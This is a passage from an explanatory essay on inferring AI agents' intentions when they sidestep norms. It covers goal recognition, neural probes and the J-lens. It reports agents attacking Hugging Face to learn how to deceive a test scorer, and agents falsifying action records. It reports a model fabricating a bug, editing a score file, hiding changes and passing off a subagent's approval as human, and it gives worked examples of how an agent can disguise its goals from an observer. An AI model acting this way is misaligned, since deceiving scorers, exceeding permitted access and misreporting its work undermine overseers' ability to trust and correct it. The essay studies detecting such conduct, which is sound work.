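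The auditor could add a fourth candidate, "store energy and supply the neighbour". The method handles such joint goals easily, since the planner only has to find a plan that achieves both. Every plan for both needs the draw, the delivery and the purchase, so if the delivery always comes before the purchase, the likelihood is 1 and the joint goal becomes the most probable candidate, at 0.44. The joint goal fairly describes what each controller wanted, but a goal in this method is a set of facts that the agent wants to make true, and both controllers want the same facts. The method can't express that one of them supplies its neighbour in order to be allowed to buy. The usual definition of the task, set out in *Removing Planner Bias in Goal Recognition Through Multi-Plan Dataset Generation* (2026), also assumes that exactly one candidate is correct.

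How the auditor interprets an outside shortage depends on what the auditor knows. Ramírez and Geffner assume that both the agent and the observer know the starting situation completely. If the auditor knows the pool held only 8 units, the draw has the same plan cost whether the controller wanted to store energy or run the building, so it favours neither goal. An auditor who believed the pool was full would mistake the effect of the shortage for the controller's choice.

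In the case of the mistake, the log shows a draw of 10 and a purchase. The method then gives storing energy a probability of 0.73 and running the building 0.27, so it finds the right goal. But the likelihoods are only about 0.0001 and 0.00005. Neither goal explains why a controller would pay 10 for a forbidden purchase, and the final probabilities don't show this because they are scaled to add up to 1. An auditor should therefore check the likelihoods too. When all the likelihoods are tiny, the agent may have believed something false.

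The method also considers only the best plan that fits the log and the best plan that doesn't. If a goal has four equally good plans and only one fits the log, that plan should have a probability of one quarter, but the formula gives it one half. Ramírez and Geffner acknowledge this approximation, which works well when the best plan is much better than the rest.

The logs in the experiments contained between 10% and 100% of the actions in a hidden plan. On block puzzles with 20 possible words, an exact planner always ranked the true word among the most likely, but it took between 20 and 35 minutes per puzzle. A fast planner that stopped at the first plan it found took about 53 seconds, but with half of the actions in the log, it ranked the true word among the most likely in only 54% of the puzzles. On problems about a hacker attacking servers, the fast planner took four to six seconds and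 always ranked the true goal among the most likely.

### Accidents as failed plans

Suppose the controller only wants to run the building, plans carelessly and draws 8 units. It then notices the error and asks for 2 more, but the pool has closed for the evening. It is now short, so it buys. The request for 2 more units is good evidence of an accident, since a controller that wanted to be short wouldn't try to end the shortage. To use this evidence, an observer needs a model of how agents make mistakes.

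Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, model the agent as a planner that doesn't look far enough ahead. The agent searches for a plan for a limited, randomly drawn number of steps, then carries out the most promising partial plan it has found. When that plan runs out, or something unexpected happens, it searches again. The search is also slightly random, so the agent sometimes explores a poor option first.

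The program Sequential Inverse Plan Search starts with a collection of hypotheses, each consisting of a goal and a partial plan. Whenever the agent acts, the program gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted the action and less to the others. It extends a hypothesis only when its partial plan has run out, so it doesn't have to work out a complete plan for every goal in advance.

In one test, an agent moves through a maze to collect one of three gems. Some gems are behind locked doors, and each key opens only one door. The agent wants the blue gem and uses its only key on the first door in the way, without noticing that it needs two more keys to get any further. It can now never reach the blue gem. A cost-based recogniser would rule out the blue gem as the goal, because no plan that includes the agent's actions can succeed. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues' program correctly infers that the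 agent wanted the blue gem, because an agent that searches only briefly for a plan would have made this mistake.

The same reasoning helps with a failed attempt to create an exception. If the controller draws 8 units so that it can buy, then finds that the grid has sold out, no plan for storing energy can succeed that evening. Ramírez and Geffner's method so has no finite plan cost to compare for this goal, but a model of limited planners can still treat the draw as the first step of a plan that failed.

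Zhi-Xuan and colleagues compared their program with inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an agent's rewards from its behaviour and usually treats mistakes as random slips in single actions. They asked eight people to judge the agent's goal at intervals in ten mazes, six of which contained failures or detours. The program's answers correlated with the average human answer at 0.89, and those of inverse reinforcement learning at 0.51. After the agent had turned back for a second key, inverse reinforcement learning still rated the wrong gem as more likely, because it treated the turn as a slip. The sample was very small, and the researchers describe the study as a pilot.

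The program was also more accurate than the standard version of the rival in three of four domains. Three-quarters of the way through a task, it ranked the true goal first in 74% of the maze problems and 87% of problems about a hacker with 20 possible goals. The standard rival scored 33% and 5%, no better than guessing, mainly because its calculations hadn't converged. A version of the rival that had seen all the test routes in advance scored 80% and 100%, though nobody could use that version in practice.

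The model relies on an assumed level of carelessness in agents, which can be too high or too low. In the mazes, accuracy fell from 73% to 53% when the agents gave up searching much sooner than assumed. In an investigation, an observer who expects very careless agents will explain almost any shortage as an oversight, so a controller could escape suspicion by seeming incompetent.

The model doesn't cover the controller with the faulty meter either. Its equations assume that the agent plans from the true state of the world and that only the observer can be mistaken about it. With the faulty meter, the agent is mistaken and the observer is not. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also note that their program treats every goal as final and doesn't infer hierarchies in which one goal serves another. The shortage in the loophole is a goal that serves another.

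### How people judge intentions

People routinely infer intentions from a single action, and their moral judgments depend heavily on the intentions they infer. Levine, Mikhail and Leslie (2018) give the example of someone who raises a hand and hits a person who has just stood up. We blame the person who raised the hand more if they meant to hit someone than if they only wanted to answer a question.

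*Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) models how people infer intentions from actions. Like the causal tests described earlier, the model counts an outcome as intended if the agent would have chosen differently without it. But the observer doesn't know what the agent values, so the model generates many possible agents, each with its own desires and moral norms, and computes what each would do. It discards those that would have acted differently from the real agent. The share of the remaining agents that intended harm is its estimate of the probability that the real one did.

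The researchers tested the model against the judgments of 100 people recruited online. The participants read about Hank, who diverts a runaway trolley from one track to another. Each track had one, two or five strangers on it, or Hank's brother, in 11 combinations. They said whether Hank's action was permissible, whether he acted in order to kill the people on the side track, and whether he acted in order to save those on the main track.

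In every combination, participants were more likely to think that Hank acted to save people than that he acted to kill them. They most suspected him of wanting to kill when he saved no more lives than he took, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. If he killed two strangers to save one, participants tended to infer that he wanted the two dead. If the one he saved was his brother, his wish to save him was a better explanation, and participants judged the act more permissible.

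The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.97 with the average answers. The model had five adjustable parameters, which makes the fit less impressive, although a version with three still reached 0.95. In the best-fitting version, judgments of permissibility depended 80% on the inferred intention to harm and 20% on the number of lives saved or lost. The model started from a low probability that anyone wants to kill. Kupfer et al. (2026), in *Mental states*, point out that moral judgments also depend on the people affected, for instance on whether they consented, which this model leaves out.

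Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues' model helps to explain why the pretext works. Suppose that 5% of controllers that share energy do so as a pretext and the other 95% are generous. Both kinds leave the same log on an ordinary evening, so the probability of a pretext stays at 5%. A controller that makes itself short without supplying anyone lacks this kind of innocent explanation, as did MacPherson, the police officer who kept his cash deposits just below the reporting limit.

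### Planners and learned recognisers

The recognisers described so far rely on an explicit description of actions and their effects. Writing one is slow, and a planner may take minutes to answer. Researchers have tried to shorten the planner's delay while keeping explicit descriptions. One approach uses landmarks, facts that every plan for a goal must bring about at some point. In the energy controller's case, a shortage is a landmark for storing energy lawfully. A recogniser can check how many of a goal's landmarks the agent has already reached without computing complete plans. *Landmark-Based Plan Recognition* (2016) reports higher accuracy than Ramírez and Geffner's methods, which took from twice to about ten times as long. *Goal Recognition via Linear Programming* (2024) describes another extension from 2016, which deals explicitly with missing and misleading observations.

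Other recognisers learn from experience. In *Goal Recognition as Reinforcement Learning*, Amado, Mirsky and Meneguzzi (2022) train a separate Q-function for each candidate goal by letting a learner practise reaching it. They then find the Q-function that best matches the logged actions, using several measures. MaxUtil adds up the Q-values of those actions. Another measure, based on KL divergence, compares the actions with the policy that the Q-function implies.

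They tested these measures against Ramírez and Geffner's planner-based method on the same block puzzles, Tower of Hanoi puzzles and grid mazes. Each problem had four similar candidate goals. For the noisy tests, they forced the agent into a short detour, which added four unnecessary actions. These are some of the accuracy scores:

| Actions in the log | Domain | KL divergence | MaxUtil | Planner |
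|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Blocks | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.44 |
| 10% | Hanoi | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.50 |
| 10% | Grid | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| All | Blocks | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| All | Hanoi | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.78 |
| All | Grid | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Half, with a detour | Blocks | 0.62 | 0.95 | 0.84 |
| Half, with a detour | Hanoi | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.68 |
| Half, with a detour | Grid | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

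The learned recognisers do much better than the planner when most of the log is missing. When the agent takes a detour and half the log is available, the planner does better than they do in the grid, and it also does better than KL divergence in the block puzzles.

Amado and colleagues' accuracy measure makes the planner look worse than it is. It gives credit for every wrong goal that a method rejects, as well as for accepting the right one. With four candidates, a method that names a single wrong goal scores 0.5, while one that lists all four as tied scores 0.25. The planner often reports ties. With 10% of the log, its list included the true goal in at least 90% of the problems in each domain, compared with 80% to 90% for KL divergence. A household robot fetching a spoon needs a single answer, but for an auditor deciding whether to accuse someone, a tie is more useful than a confident guess,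 and in the case of the pretext a tie is the correct result.

Learning also moves computation to an earlier training stage. Amado and colleagues trained each Q-function for 500 episodes and concede that this takes more computation than running a planner for each goal. After training, the recogniser only has to look up values for the logged actions. But if an auditor thinks of a new candidate goal, someone has to train another Q-function, whereas a planner-based recogniser only needs two more runs of the planner. In *ODGR*, Shamir, Taylor and colleagues (2024) try to remove the need for this extra training by transferring what a recogniser has learnt about old goals to new ones, and they have shown that this is feasible in a navigation task.

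*Goal Recognition as a Deep Learning Task* (Chiari, Gerevini and colleagues, 2022) describes GRNet, a neural network that takes as input only the names of the logged actions and gives every possible fact a score between 0 and 1 for being part of the agent's goal. GRNet compares candidate goals by adding up the scores of the facts in each, so it needs training only once per domain to handle any new goal made up of the same facts. The training requires many solved examples, which a planner can generate. Chiari and colleagues call this a combined approach because it uses a symbolic model to produce the training data and a network to recognize the goals. They report better accuracy and speed than a leading planner-based system in six domains.

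Two features of GRNet would cause trouble in cases of norm avoidance. First, it adds up scores that are never negative, so a joint goal can't score lower than either of its parts. "Store energy and supply the neighbour" would always score at least as high as "store energy", whatever the log contained. Second, GRNet works without information about the starting situation. This is useful when that information is missing, but it makes the loophole and the outside shortage look identical if both logs contain "drew 8, bought".

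More recent recognisers need even less human preparation. Nageris, Meneguzzi and Mirsky (2025), in *Goal Recognition using Actor-Critic Optimization*, train neural policies from unstructured data and report that their system outperforms earlier ones in continuous settings and uses much less computing and memory. According to *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (2026), neuro-symbolic recognisers, which combine networks with explicit models, handle noise and missing observations and answer quickly when there are many candidates.

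Most of these results come from plans that other planners generated, so a recogniser may partly be learning patterns specific to one planner. None of the tests described here involved an agent exploiting an exception. The planner-based method has another advantage for an auditor, which is that it can explain its answer by showing the two plans behind each likelihood. Anyone can then check that storing energy without the short draw would have cost 10. A network that outputs a score of 0.9 gives no such explanation, although researchers have ways of looking for one inside the network.

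### Agents that hide their goals

Recognisers are usually built on the assumption that an agent chooses its plan without caring who is watching. An agent that wants to hide its goal can instead choose actions that also suit a more innocent one. If these actions are less efficient than its best plan, the formula treats the difference as evidence against the true goal. With β at 1, an extra plan cost of 2 reduces the likelihood of the true goal to 0.12, which leaves the observer worse off than having no log.

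The pretext controller doesn't even have to pay for its disguise, since the gift is worth 0.5 to it.

An observer could respond by adding a candidate goal such as "store energy while appearing generous". This goal and real generosity both explain the log perfectly, so the prior probabilities again decide the result. Such a goal would also explain almost any innocent behaviour, which makes it hard to refute.

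Repeated observations are more useful if they include evenings when the grid has sold out, because sharing then still brings the generous controller 5 but costs the pretext controller 0.5. If the same formula is applied to these gains, with β at 1, the generous controller fails to share on fewer than 1% of such evenings and the pretext controller on about 62%. A single sold-out evening without a gift would therefore raise the probability of a pretext from 5% to about 83%. (These figures too are worked out for the example.)

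But a pretext controller that takes the auditor into account could share on sold-out evenings as well. It would lose 0.5 each time, whereas it gains 3.5 on an ordinary evening. If discovery would end its purchases, the disguise leaves it better off as long as there are fewer than seven sold-out evenings for every ordinary one. *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* notes that goal recognisers have generally not dealt with such repeated contests, so it uses a neural recogniser that can learn as its observer.

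Honest agents have the opposite problem, since they need to make their goals clear to others. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners*, by Persiani and Hellström, describes a method for choosing plans that best distinguish an agent's goal from the alternatives to an observer. The generous controller could do this by sharing on an ordinary evening and then not buying. It would give up 4 but still come out 5 ahead, while a pretext controller that did the same would lose 0.5 and miss the purchase it shared to make.

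## Intentions read from neural networks and language models

An auditor can't tell genuine sharing from the pretext using a log alone, but has more evidence if they can look inside the controller. A controller that is a trained neural network has no written goals, but some of its activations, the numbers its units produce as it processes an input, may carry the same information as written goals would. Researchers have found ways to read this information, and to change it to see whether the network then behaves differently. Language models can also write out their reasoning, which looks much like a written intention but may not drive their actions.

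### Planned moves inside a puzzle-playing network

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for plans in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes around a small walled grid until each is on a target. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network was model-free, meaning that nobody had given it a program for predicting the results of its moves.

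The researchers used probes. A probe is a small, separate classifier that tries to work out one fact from a network's activations. Here the fact was which way the network would next push a box off a given square: up, down, left, right or never. The researchers let the network play 3,000 games, recorded its activations, and labelled each square with what happened there later in the game. For each possible answer k, the probe calculates a score:

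score_k = w_k · g

Here g is the list of the square's 32 activations, and w_k is a list of 32 weights that the probe learns for answer k. The dot means multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. The probe predicts the answer with the highest score.

The probe has only 160 weights, so it is unlikely to be solving the puzzle itself. To check, Bush and colleagues trained other probes on the board instead of the network's activations, and these did far worse. The network had apparently computed where the boxes would go, and the probe only had to read the result.

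A second set of probes read where the player would walk. Their outputs, drawn as arrows on the board, usually formed connected routes from the boxes to the targets. In some games the network started with a short route, then switched to a longer one because the short one was blocked. When the researchers made the network wait five steps before moving, its plans became more accurate.

A probe can also pick up information that the network never uses. Bush and colleagues therefore changed the plan and watched what the network did. They built levels with a short route and a long one, where the network normally takes the short one. They then added the probe's own weights to the activations of chosen squares:

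g' = g + w_k

On the short route they added the weights for "never", and at the start of the long route they added the weights for the direction that leads along it. The network should then take the long route if the plan controls its moves. For comparison, they repeated this with random weights of similar size. The percentages show how often the network solved the level by the long route:

| Changed plan | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
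|---|---|---|---|
| Player's route, probe's weights | 94.6% | 90.1% | 98.8% |
| Player's route, random weights | 33.7% | 29.8% | 27.8% |
| Box's route, probe's weights | 56.2% | 72.7% | 80.6% |
| Box's route, random weights | 31.5% | 30.9% | 4.1% |

The random weights sent the player the long way in about three levels out of ten, so a change in behaviour after one intervention would prove little. But the probe's weights worked much more often, especially in the third layer. The network's plan therefore helps to produce its moves, as a goal on the stack of a BDI agent does.

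This is good evidence of planning, but a plan doesn't show which results the agent wants. Suppose an auditor trained a probe on the energy controller to detect a coming shortage. The probe would respond in the loophole, the pretext and genuine sharing, because the controller ends up short in all three. Its labels would record only whether a shortage followed, so they couldn't distinguish a shortage the controller wants from one it merely expects.

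### Language models that look for loopholes

Unlike the Sokoban network, a language model can write down its reasoning before it acts. In *Language Models Identify Ambiguities and Exploit Loopholes*, Choi, Bansal and Stengel-Eskin (2025) gave language models a goal and an ambiguous user instruction that conflicted with it. They measured how often the models interpreted the instruction in a way that served their own goal.

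Some of the ambiguities concerned what people imply. If a user tells a controller to leave "some" of the energy for a neighbour, leaving a tenth of a unit follows the literal instruction, but the user meant more than that. Other ambiguities came from sentence structure, as in "Buy energy for heating or storage during a shortage", which might restrict both kinds of purchase to shortages, or only the second. Both examples are made up for the energy controller. Choi and colleagues also tested scenarios that depended on who had power over whom.

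They found that closed models and the stronger open ones could spot such ambiguities and exploit them. The models that did so discussed both the ambiguity and the conflict between the goals explicitly. An auditor who read this reasoning would have direct evidence that the model saw the loophole and chose to use it.

The experiment shows that models can exploit loopholes more than that they tend to, because the researchers supplied the conflicting goals. It also concerns loopholes in wording, whereas the energy controller's norm is perfectly clear and the controller has to change the facts to get around it. Still, a model that can find a convenient reading of a rule can probably also find an exception whose conditions are easy to create.

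### What the Hugging Face agents wanted

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outside researchers, from the evaluation organisation METR and Redwood Research, spend six days on its premises studying what the agents had done and why. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports their findings.

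The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks. In each task, the agent must obtain a secret string by exploiting a particular weakness in a program, and the instructions rule out other methods. An estimated 30 to 40% of the programs can't be exploited in the intended way. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and they soon worked out how to produce the secret string for any task. But they believed the scorer would read the record of their actions and fail them for cheating, a check that OpenAI's version of the test didn't include. So they looked for ways to make their cheating appear legitimate, and about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face.

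According to an early account in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, the agents had broken in to steal solutions. METR concluded that they seemed mainly to want to understand how the scorer worked. On METR's account, the agents broke in to learn about the scorer so that they could deceive it and thereby pass the test.

The direct evidence was about 1,300 transcripts containing the agents' reasoning, along with more than 70,000 messages and files. In a summary with the same title, Greenblatt (2026), one of the three investigators, writes that learning how the scorer worked was the most common reason agents gave for joining. Others wanted solutions to their own tasks, or access and equipment that the group could share.

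The circumstances support the same conclusion. The agents could already produce the secret strings, and many were sure that their tasks had no legitimate solution, so stolen answers would have been of little use to them. The case against MacPherson, the police officer with 32 cash deposits, rested on a similar argument about what purpose his conduct could have served. Unlike in his case, the investigators here could also compare that argument with the agents' reasoning.

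According to METR, the agents' reasoning shows that they realised the attack was outside their task and unethical. They joined because they thought it would help the group's research into cheating, and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". Of the 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% took part. At least one refused, calling the activity malicious in a passage that a reader quotes in the LessWrong discussion of the report.

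The agents tried to falsify the record of their actions, and about 7% of the transcripts contain falsified output, though METR found only small, obvious tests. The agents showed little interest in falsifying their reasoning, because they seemed to think the scorer wouldn't read it. That makes the reasoning more credible as evidence of motive, since an agent has less reason to mislead a reader it doesn't expect.

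The analysis of the transcripts is a weaker point. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words and word fragments), so the investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol. About 5% of the agents in the attack ran on the same model. Its analyses often took the point of view of the agent they described. In one case, an agent had proposed a malicious change to Hugging Face's private code and described it as harmless. The first analysis didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second suggested that the first might have exaggerated the problem, because the other agents had approved the change. METR says it can't rule out that its analysis model misled it on purpose.

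The investigators also couldn't run the research model behind the other 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it. A causal test would be to tell a fresh agent exactly how the scorer works and see whether it still joins the attack. Without such a test, the claim about motive depends on what the agents wrote and what would have been useful to them. Readers on LessWrong also criticised the investigation's narrow scope, which excluded how the behaviour arose in training. The main finding seems likely to be right about the group, but it is less certain for any single agent.

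Most of this conduct was violation, not norm avoidance. The agents wanted to make a forbidden method look permitted, not to create a real exception. An energy controller would do the same if it tampered with its own meter to show a shortage. The ban would still apply, and the controller would know that, unlike one misled by a faulty meter.

One episode comes closer to norm avoidance. The agents had developed a custom of letting others veto risky steps. One agent announced such a step, saying it would go ahead unless somebody objected, but allowed only about 40 seconds for a reply. Nobody replied, and it went ahead, noting in its reasoning that there was no veto. If it chose the deadline to prevent a veto, it created its own permission, as the loophole controller does. But it may only have been in a hurry, and it doesn't explain the 40 seconds in the reasoning that METR reproduces.

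### Words a model is ready to say

A language model's written reasoning can leave things out, so researchers have also looked for thoughts that the model doesn't write down. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, introduces a tool called the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For a given moment in the model's processing, it lists words that the model is disposed to output, whether or not it ever outputs them.

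A language model processes text in layers, and each layer updates a long list of activations. The J-lens measures how a small change to these activations would affect the final layer, both at that point in the text and later. It averages this effect over 1,000 prompts:

J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h

lens(h) = softmax(W · norm(J h))

- h is the list of activations in the layer under study.
- h_final is the list in the last layer.
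- J is the table of average effects of the first list on the second.
- W is the model's own table for turning final activations into a score for every token.
- "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1.

The averaging separates the words the model could produce about its current state from the words this particular text is leading it to produce next. Unlike a probe, the lens doesn't require the investigator to have labelled examples or to decide in advance which concepts to look for.

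Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tests whether a model uses its representations by changing them, as in the Sokoban experiment. In one example, the researchers asked the model for the number of legs on the animal that spins webs. The lens showed "spider" partway through, although neither the question nor the answer contained the word. When the researchers replaced the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant", the model answered 6 instead of 8.

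Another experiment shows a limit of this method. The researchers gave the model a Spanish text and replaced "Spanish" with "French" in the same way. The model said the language was French and named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in it. But when asked to continue the text, it wrote fluent Spanish. Apparently, the model continues a text by a practised routine that doesn't use the patterns the lens can read. Gurnee and colleagues warn that sufficiently practised misbehaviour might bypass those patterns too.

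This is a serious limitation in cases of norm avoidance. A controller rewarded thousands of times in training for drawing 8 units and then buying may do so without representing the ban.

### Did the model know it was breaking a rule?

Gurnee and colleagues applied the lens to four incidents from Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release:

- The model failed to find a bug in some code, so it decided to insert one and present it as a discovery. "Fake" appeared in the lens before the model had written anything about deception.
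- Asked to improve a system's performance score, it edited the file that contained the score. The lens showed "manipulation" and "realistic".
- It replaced a tool's wrong result with the right one and didn't tell the user. The lens showed "hiding" and "secret".
- It got a subagent, a helper program under its direction, to approve an action, then used the approval as if a human had given it. The lens showed "fake" and "fraud" while it wrote the message, and "unsafe" when it acted.

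The last incident resembles a contrived exception, because approval can lift a ban. If the rule had accepted anyone's approval, the model would have created a real exception. Since it passed the approval off as a human's, it presumably only pretended that the exception applied. The words "fraud" and "unsafe" suggest that it had some grasp of this. In the Model Penal Code's terms, they are better evidence of knowledge than of purpose.

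However, an auditor could misread these words. In the incident with the tool, "hiding" appeared before the tool had returned the wrong result, so at that point it was not a sign of guilt. The researchers attribute the word to the model's instructions, which described its use of tools as private.

The researchers also tested models whose faults they knew. Earlier researchers had trained one of them to exploit biases in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this. "Reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens at the start of its answers, even when the question was "What is 17 times 23?" Neither word appeared for a comparison model on any of the prompts. The lens therefore picked up a lasting goal. But the model can't gain anything from a scorer's biases when it multiplies two numbers, so finding the words doesn't show that a given answer served the goal.

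Another model had learnt to cheat on coding tasks. An earlier version had trained on documents that described such cheating but had not yet practised it. That version already showed words like "fake" and "secretly" on ordinary coding requests. These words may therefore reflect what a model has learnt about rather than what it is about to do.

An auditor needs to know how often such a detector misses a deliberate case and how often it flags an innocent one. Suppose again, for illustration, that 5% of controllers that share energy do so as a pretext. If a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent ones, slightly more than half of the controllers it flags will be innocent. Measuring the real rates requires many cases in which the intention is already known. Implanting goals in models can provide such cases, but these models may not resemble those that acquire their goals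 by accident.

The lens may also help when a model is mistaken about its situation. The Decoder reports, citing METR, that agents at Anthropic also escaped their test environments to cheat on tasks. If such an agent attacks a real company's system, it matters whether it believed the system was part of the test. If it did, it was wrong about the facts, like the controller with the faulty meter. In one of Anthropic's staged scenarios, the lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading. Similar words in a real attack would suggest the agent thought it was in a test, but they wouldn't show which systems it thought the test included.

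### Can an artificial agent be insincere?

Alcaraz claims that artificial agents cannot have insincere intentions. This is reasonable for his own learners, which make no statements about themselves, but wrong for agents that run on language models. The agent that submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code gave it a harmless-sounding description that misstated its purpose. Claude Opus 4.6 presented a bug it had made up as one it had found. The model that exploited its scorers' biases had learnt to conceal its goal, but only because researchers trained it to, so it shows that such insincerity is possible, not that it is common. Greenblatt reports that the agents in the Hugging Face attack rarely seemed to want to deceive people and mostly wanted to deceive the scorer.

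A model's explanation can also differ from what drives its action without any intention to deceive. Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as better animal welfare or cheaper food. They then started its answer for it with the option it had rejected. The lens showed a prominent "BUT", yet the model went on to argue for that option in 88% of cases. When they started its answer with a factual error or an obviously wrong claim about someone else's preferences, it defended the claim only 3% of the time. Someone who read only the argument about animal welfare would have got the model's preference backwards.

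In the staged scenario with "fake" and "fictional", the model's stated reason was partly right. The model, again Sonnet 4.5, works as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. In 180 runs it never attempted blackmail, and in 71% of them it wrote that the situation was a test. When the researchers removed the patterns for words such as "fake", "scenario" and "simulation", it mentioned a test in only 3% of the runs and attempted blackmail in 13 out of 180.

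The drop from 71% to 3% is weak evidence about what the model believed. The lens finds patterns that make a model more likely to say certain words, so removing those patterns would reduce talk of tests even if the model still suspected one. The 13 blackmail attempts are more informative because they suggest that suspecting a test was one reason for the model's good behaviour, as its own reasoning had indicated.

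But in most runs without those patterns, the model still refused, now saying that blackmail is wrong. The suspicion and the principle may each have been enough to make it refuse in the original runs, like the generous controller's two motives. If so, the reason the model wrote down was genuine but incomplete, and an auditor who relied on it would have underestimated the model's principles.

### Symbolic and learned representations compared

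The table compares written goals and plans, such as those of a BDI agent, with the two ways of reading a network.

| Question | Written goals and plans | Probe | J-lens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the vocabulary? | the programmer | the investigator | the model's own tokens |
| Can it show an exception that nobody foresaw? | yes, if the agent plans with explicit statements about it | only after someone trains a probe for it | possibly, if a single token names it |
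| What causes errors? | plans that disguise their purpose | wrong guesses, and information the network doesn't use | ambiguous words, and routines that bypass the lens |
| What is the main cost? | writing the plans | labelled examples for each concept | interpreting long lists of words |
| What does an outside checker need? | the code | the network, the probe and its data | the network |
| Does the representation cause the act? | yes, if the program acts on it | the investigator has to test this | the investigator has to test this |

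The difference in vocabulary matters most for unforeseen exceptions. Suppose the norm also lets the controller buy on maintenance days, and a trained controller learns to schedule maintenance whenever energy is cheap. A probe for shortages would miss this. The lens might show "maintenance" or "excuse", so the auditor would at least know where to look.

Despite this breadth, the J-lens's output lacks structure. In its basic form, it produces single tokens, not sentences. If it produced "short", "allowed" and "buy" for a controller, the controller might have become short in order to buy, or it might have noticed after its gift that it was now allowed to buy. A BDI agent's stack distinguishes these cases by placing one goal under another.

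An outsider can also check a verdict about written plans more easily. Anyone with the code can rerun a model checker and get the same proof. Anthropic has released code for its lens and helped provide a demonstration on open models. Hugging Face's post *J-Space* explains the method and reproduces a small example. But to check what Anthropic found in Claude, an outsider would need access to Claude's activations, and two people with that access could still disagree about what a word means. Gurnee and colleagues say only that "realistic" was "likely" a sign that the model wanted its false data to look plausible.

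The model checker needed only seconds to check each statement about the unmanned aircraft, though the scenario was tiny. By comparison, the investigators of the Hugging Face attack used about $400,000 worth of computing at list prices, mainly to read text. Interpreting the activations behind that text would have been extra work.

### Turning activations into symbols

Some designs could combine the two approaches by translating a network's activations into explicit statements and then applying a written rule to them. The Sokoban probes already do the translation. An ordinary program could use the arrows they produce to check whether the planned route crosses a forbidden square before the network moves. To apply the rule for deliberate defeat, the auditor would need statements about what the controller believes, what it intends, and which of its goals are means to others.

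A translation is easy to produce and hard to justify. For the symbol "short" in the energy controller, the auditor would have to show several things:

- The symbol is accurate on evenings unlike those used to train the probe.
- It means "short" and not something that usually accompanies a shortage. On ordinary evenings the controller is short exactly when it may buy, so a probe for one would detect the other equally well. The auditor needs unusual evenings, such as one when the ban is lifted for everybody.
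- Changing the activations behind it changes the controller's behaviour in the way the meaning predicts, and random changes of the same size don't.
- The controller has no other route to the same action that avoids the symbol, as the language model did when it continued the Spanish text.

Bush and colleagues made a good case for the first and third points in Sokoban. The last point is the hardest to establish because it is a claim about everything else in the network.

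The relation "in order to" raises a further problem, since no single pattern of activations need represent it. An auditor could infer it by changing a belief. Suppose the auditor can erase the controller's belief that a shortage lifts the ban, just before it decides how much to draw. Suppose also that the auditor can read whether it believes it is short when it buys. These are the results for the five versions, worked out for this example:

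| Version | Units requested | Units requested without the belief | Believes it is short when it buys? | Really short? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loophole | 8 | 10 | yes | yes |
| Pretext | 8 | 10 | yes | yes |
| Genuine sharing | 8 | 8 | yes | yes |
| Outside shortage | 10 | 10 | yes | yes |
| Mistake | 10 | 10 | yes | no |

A false belief distinguishes the mistaken controller. For the others, the auditor applies the but-for test by changing the controller's belief instead of the norm. This avoids telling a language model that the rules are different, which might make it suspect a test.

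Like the earlier tests, this one would find that a controller did not defeat the norm on purpose if "draw 8, buy" had become a habit, because erasing the belief would not change what it does.
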